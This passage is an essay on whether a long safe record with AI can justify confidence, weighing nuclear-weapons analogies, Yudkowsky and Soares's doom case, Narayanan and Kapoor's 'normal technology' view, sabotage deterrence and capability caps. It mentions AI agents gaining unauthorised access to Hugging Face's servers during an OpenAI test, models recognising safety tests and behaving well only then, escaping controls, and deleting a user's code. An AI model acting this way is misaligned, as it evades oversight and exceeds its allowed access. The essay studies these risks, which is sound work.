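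None of this makes disaster nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI could take over but rejects the view, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that the chance is above 98%. That objection seems right if the only support for the figure is the single-attempt argument. If tests before the decisive step can't show that the system will be safe, they can't show that it will be lethal either, so a figure like 98% needs a separate argument that training will usually produce the wrong aims.

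*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces an essay in which the AI company Mechanize makes a harsher complaint, that the case for doom cannot be falsified. Barak also suspects that no evidence from today's systems would move Yudkowsky and Soares. When he asked what would, one participant offered two tests. The first was for models to fail almost none of the safety tasks within their abilities, without refusing proper requests or deleting a user's code. The second was for researchers to fully explain GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. The participant would not expect either result to change their overall view, which rather supports the complaint, but developers could try to do both.

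### Gradual adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A system would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with more important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole to get its owner paperclips quickly would never be put in a position to do much more harm.

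A safe record with AI is informative if each increase in the AI's responsibility is small and resembles the last. The best example offered of this pattern is self-driving cars. Developers have let the cars drive in gradually harder conditions over more than two decades, and companies with poor safety records fell behind. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports both sides. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning. Hospitals discovered the failure through use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the example also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that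 a system can pass its tests and then fail in the conditions that matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that accidents with civilian AI should instead be compared to accidents with nuclear power, because the harm falls mainly on the country that was careless. They set military AI aside. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which was given a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out a collision. They contrast this with nuclear war, where they say more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

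If a risk may be zero, a long safe record could quickly raise confidence that it is. Suppose someone gives even odds to zero and to 5% a year. After thirty safe years, the probability of zero rises to 82%. But it rises only if the danger was present during those years, and stays at 50% if the danger begins at a level of capability that no AI system had reached. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there is no set of similar past events to base them on. That objection applies equally to low estimates derived from a safe run.

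*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They don't claim to know what comes after the period they describe, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". Gradual change up to 2056 would confirm their forecast for that period but give little evidence about the next one.

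They also think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The July intrusion counts against that claim, because the agents were in a test inside OpenAI and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face's servers on the basis of good performance elsewhere.

### What has restrained nuclear weapons and what could restrain AI

Confidence in a record should depend on its causes, and several things that probably helped prevent nuclear use are weak or missing for AI.

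| Cause of restraint | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few possessors | Nine states, which needed enriched uranium or plutonium | Many developers, with rivals months behind |
| Retaliation | Each side can destroy the other | No threat deters an accident |
| A vivid first use | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None |
| Slow change | Basic designs are decades old | A new leading model every few months |
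| Human decision | A weapon does nothing until someone fires it | Agents can take harmful steps that nobody ordered |

The clearest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is scarcity. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that nuclear controls took enormous effort, and even military confrontation, but were at least partly enforceable because building a bomb requires material that is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are public and they think export controls on chips cause a delay of a few months at most. Governments would also have to keep rebuilding controls on AI as the technology changed, whereas they built the nuclear regime once.

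Fear of retaliation deters someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it might restrain a government that wanted to use AI as a weapon. It does little to restrain a company that sincerely believes its next model is safe, because the company doesn't expect to do anything that calls for punishment.

Hiroshima showed people what the norm against nuclear use is meant to prevent. A terrible but limited AI disaster might provide a similar example, though nobody should hope for one. If catastrophe comes without a smaller disaster first, there will be no survivors to form a norm, or none with the power to enforce it.

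The last two rows affect how much a safe run tells us, as well as the risk itself. Because the bomb changed slowly, officials had decades to learn its dangers, and most of what they learned stayed true. The bomb also could not act by itself, so a cautious leader could prevent nuclear use by not ordering it, barring accidents and disobedient officers. A cautious leader of an AI company has less control over the outcome.

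### Proposals for supplying the missing restraints

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by quietly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The scheme is attractive because it doesn't require a treaty or trust between rivals.

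The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat is much weaker. Nuclear retaliation destroys the attacker's country, while sabotage takes away the prize and some expensive equipment. A state that weighs costs would hold back only if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance that rivals detect the project in time and stop it, L is what the state then loses, and G is what it gains if they fail. If dominance is worth ten times the lost equipment, p has to be above 91%. With nuclear retaliation, where the loss may be a thousand times the gain, about 0.1% is enough. A training run is also harder to see than a missile launch. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to monitoring data centres, that it becomes impractical as training gets cheaper, would apply here too.

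Preventive strikes are the closer historical parallel. The strikes on Iraq's reactor and Iran's nuclear sites hit countries without nuclear weapons, and neither Washington nor Moscow ever carried one out against a nuclear-armed rival. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would hit a nuclear-armed state, so the scheme could raise the risk of nuclear use, which nuclear deterrence is meant to reduce.

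Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop all development of superintelligence. They think even a good regulator would probably let a dangerous project through, because the evidence for its safety would look overwhelming, much as the evidence for Newton's theory did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same case in *The Problem*. The paper starts from the leading companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a human can.

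Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the knowledge is already too widespread for such controls, and that enforcing them would take ever harsher measures as costs fell. Concentrating AI in a few hands would also create single points of failure. In 2026 they added that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the controls entirely. They prefer to make society better able to absorb harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to find software flaws. This is sensible against misuse, but they acknowledge that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

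A successful ban on superintelligence would also produce a long safe record, which would show that the ban worked but not whether superintelligence was safe to build. A government that lifted the ban because forty years had passed safely would be repeating the mistake about thresholds.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a middle course in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating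 everything is not the future we want*.

Of these proposals, this one would do the most to make a safe record informative, because it would replace one large step with several smaller ones and leave time between them. But setting the limits requires a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, taken before the model's later training. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one measure among others. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers Anthropic's collaboration but objects that perplexity misses what models learn in later training. Kaplan adds that a limit on perplexity would be easy to game and would push developers towards more of that training.

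Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests how much this matters for open-weight models. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best of these models, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' models. If it does, two years under a cap would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Later models released under the cap would then be more capable than earlier ones, so their safe record would not be a record at constant capability.

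### Evidence that would add more than elapsed time

If AI capability actually stayed fixed during a pause, people could estimate risk from the track record in the usual way, especially the risk of lesser failures, which happen often enough to count. Those estimates would no longer apply once capability increased, but people would at least have a baseline.

Tests under realistic pressure could justify more confidence. Suppose a dangerous model would take an apparent chance to escape its controls half the time, and a sound one 1% of the time. If a model held back in ten separate tests, the results would favour soundness by more than 900 to one. But if one dangerous model in five recognised every test and behaved well, ten passes would favour soundness by only about 4.5 to one, and a thousand passes would do no better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that can be fooled by fake opportunities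 is not the one that matters. Tests are therefore much stronger evidence if researchers can also show that the model took them for real.

For a long safe run with AI to justify the same confidence, researchers would need some understanding of how models work inside. If they could identify what makes a model deceive people, and show that the cause was absent, they could explain the safe record as astronomers can explain the sunrise. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of an AI's thinking might predict what it would do with real power, but they object that the theory itself would be untested on an AI with that much power.

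Researchers could partly test such theories by predicting, before each new generation of models appears, how it will fail and which safeguards will hold. This would also test Barak's hope that lessons from earlier problems will carry over to the next one. Ten successful predictions would support the method of prediction, which can more plausibly be treated as constant than the models can. Large jumps in capability would make better tests than small ones.

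It also matters where a dangerous sequence of events stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the route to catastrophe into four stages: an initial failure, its spread, people failing to intervene, and people failing to recover. They argue that evidence about one stage does not establish the rest. A record in which staff regularly caught failures at the first stage, by means they could explain, would justify more confidence than an equally long one in which failures spread and then died out. METR could not explain why so many agents' runs ended suddenly in the July intrusion, and that deserves close study.
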